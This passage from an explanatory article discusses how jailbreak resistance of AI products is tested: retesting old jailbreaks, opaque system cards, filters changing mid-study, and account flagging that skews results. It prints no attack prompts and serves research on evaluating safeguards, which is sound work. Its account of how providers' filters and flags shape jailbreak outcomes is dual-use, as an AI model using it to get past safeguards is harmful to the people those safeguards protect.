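The Astra tests provide the best evidence that such fixes last. OpenAI retried its collection of old jailbreaks and found no material decline in protection. Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. But Astra also had better refusal training than earlier models, so these results can't show how much of the protection came from repaired filters. OpenAI's automated searches also found new jailbreaks, so fixing known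 attacks doesn't prevent new ones.

### What outsiders cannot check

The public system cards leave out some information that could help attackers. OpenAI says its card's description of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which its leadership used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient. Keeping these details secret is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust the company's account of the evidence.

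Outside reviewers of ChatGPT agent disagreed about the value of that account. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the detailed card and extensive outside testing as good practice but left open whether the framework would prevent misuse. An online review, *ChatGPT Agent*, was more critical, arguing that OpenAI's standard for protecting its models from theft was so vague that outsiders would find it practically impossible to disprove a claim to have met it.

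Outsiders also usually can't measure a filter's effect on a closed model, because ordinary customers can't switch the filter off. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for UK AISI. Publishing even approximate success rates with and without each safeguard would be much more informative than publishing the number of jailbreaks found.

A product may also change between tests. Providers can update filters without notice, and OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds differ between products and will continue to change. Anthropic revised its description of one safeguard two days after publishing the Fable 5 system card, though it recorded the change. If a jailbreak works in June and fails in September, the provider may have changed the filter, the model or both.

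Testing can also change the system. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts flagged as high risk. Suppose a researcher sends 500 jailbreaks from one account, and OpenAI applies the stricter setting after the first 200. The remaining 300 will appear less effective than they would from a new account. If the researcher tested prose first and verse second, the change could make verse look like the weaker attack.

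Testing the prompts in random order would prevent a change in the system during the test from consistently favouring one style of prompt. Repeating a few identical prompts throughout the test could reveal such a change, although random variation in the answers would make a small one hard to detect. It would be more reliable for the provider to give researchers a fixed version of the model and filters and to record any change in their account's status. Even then, the results would apply to that version and type of account, and might not apply to the product other people use.
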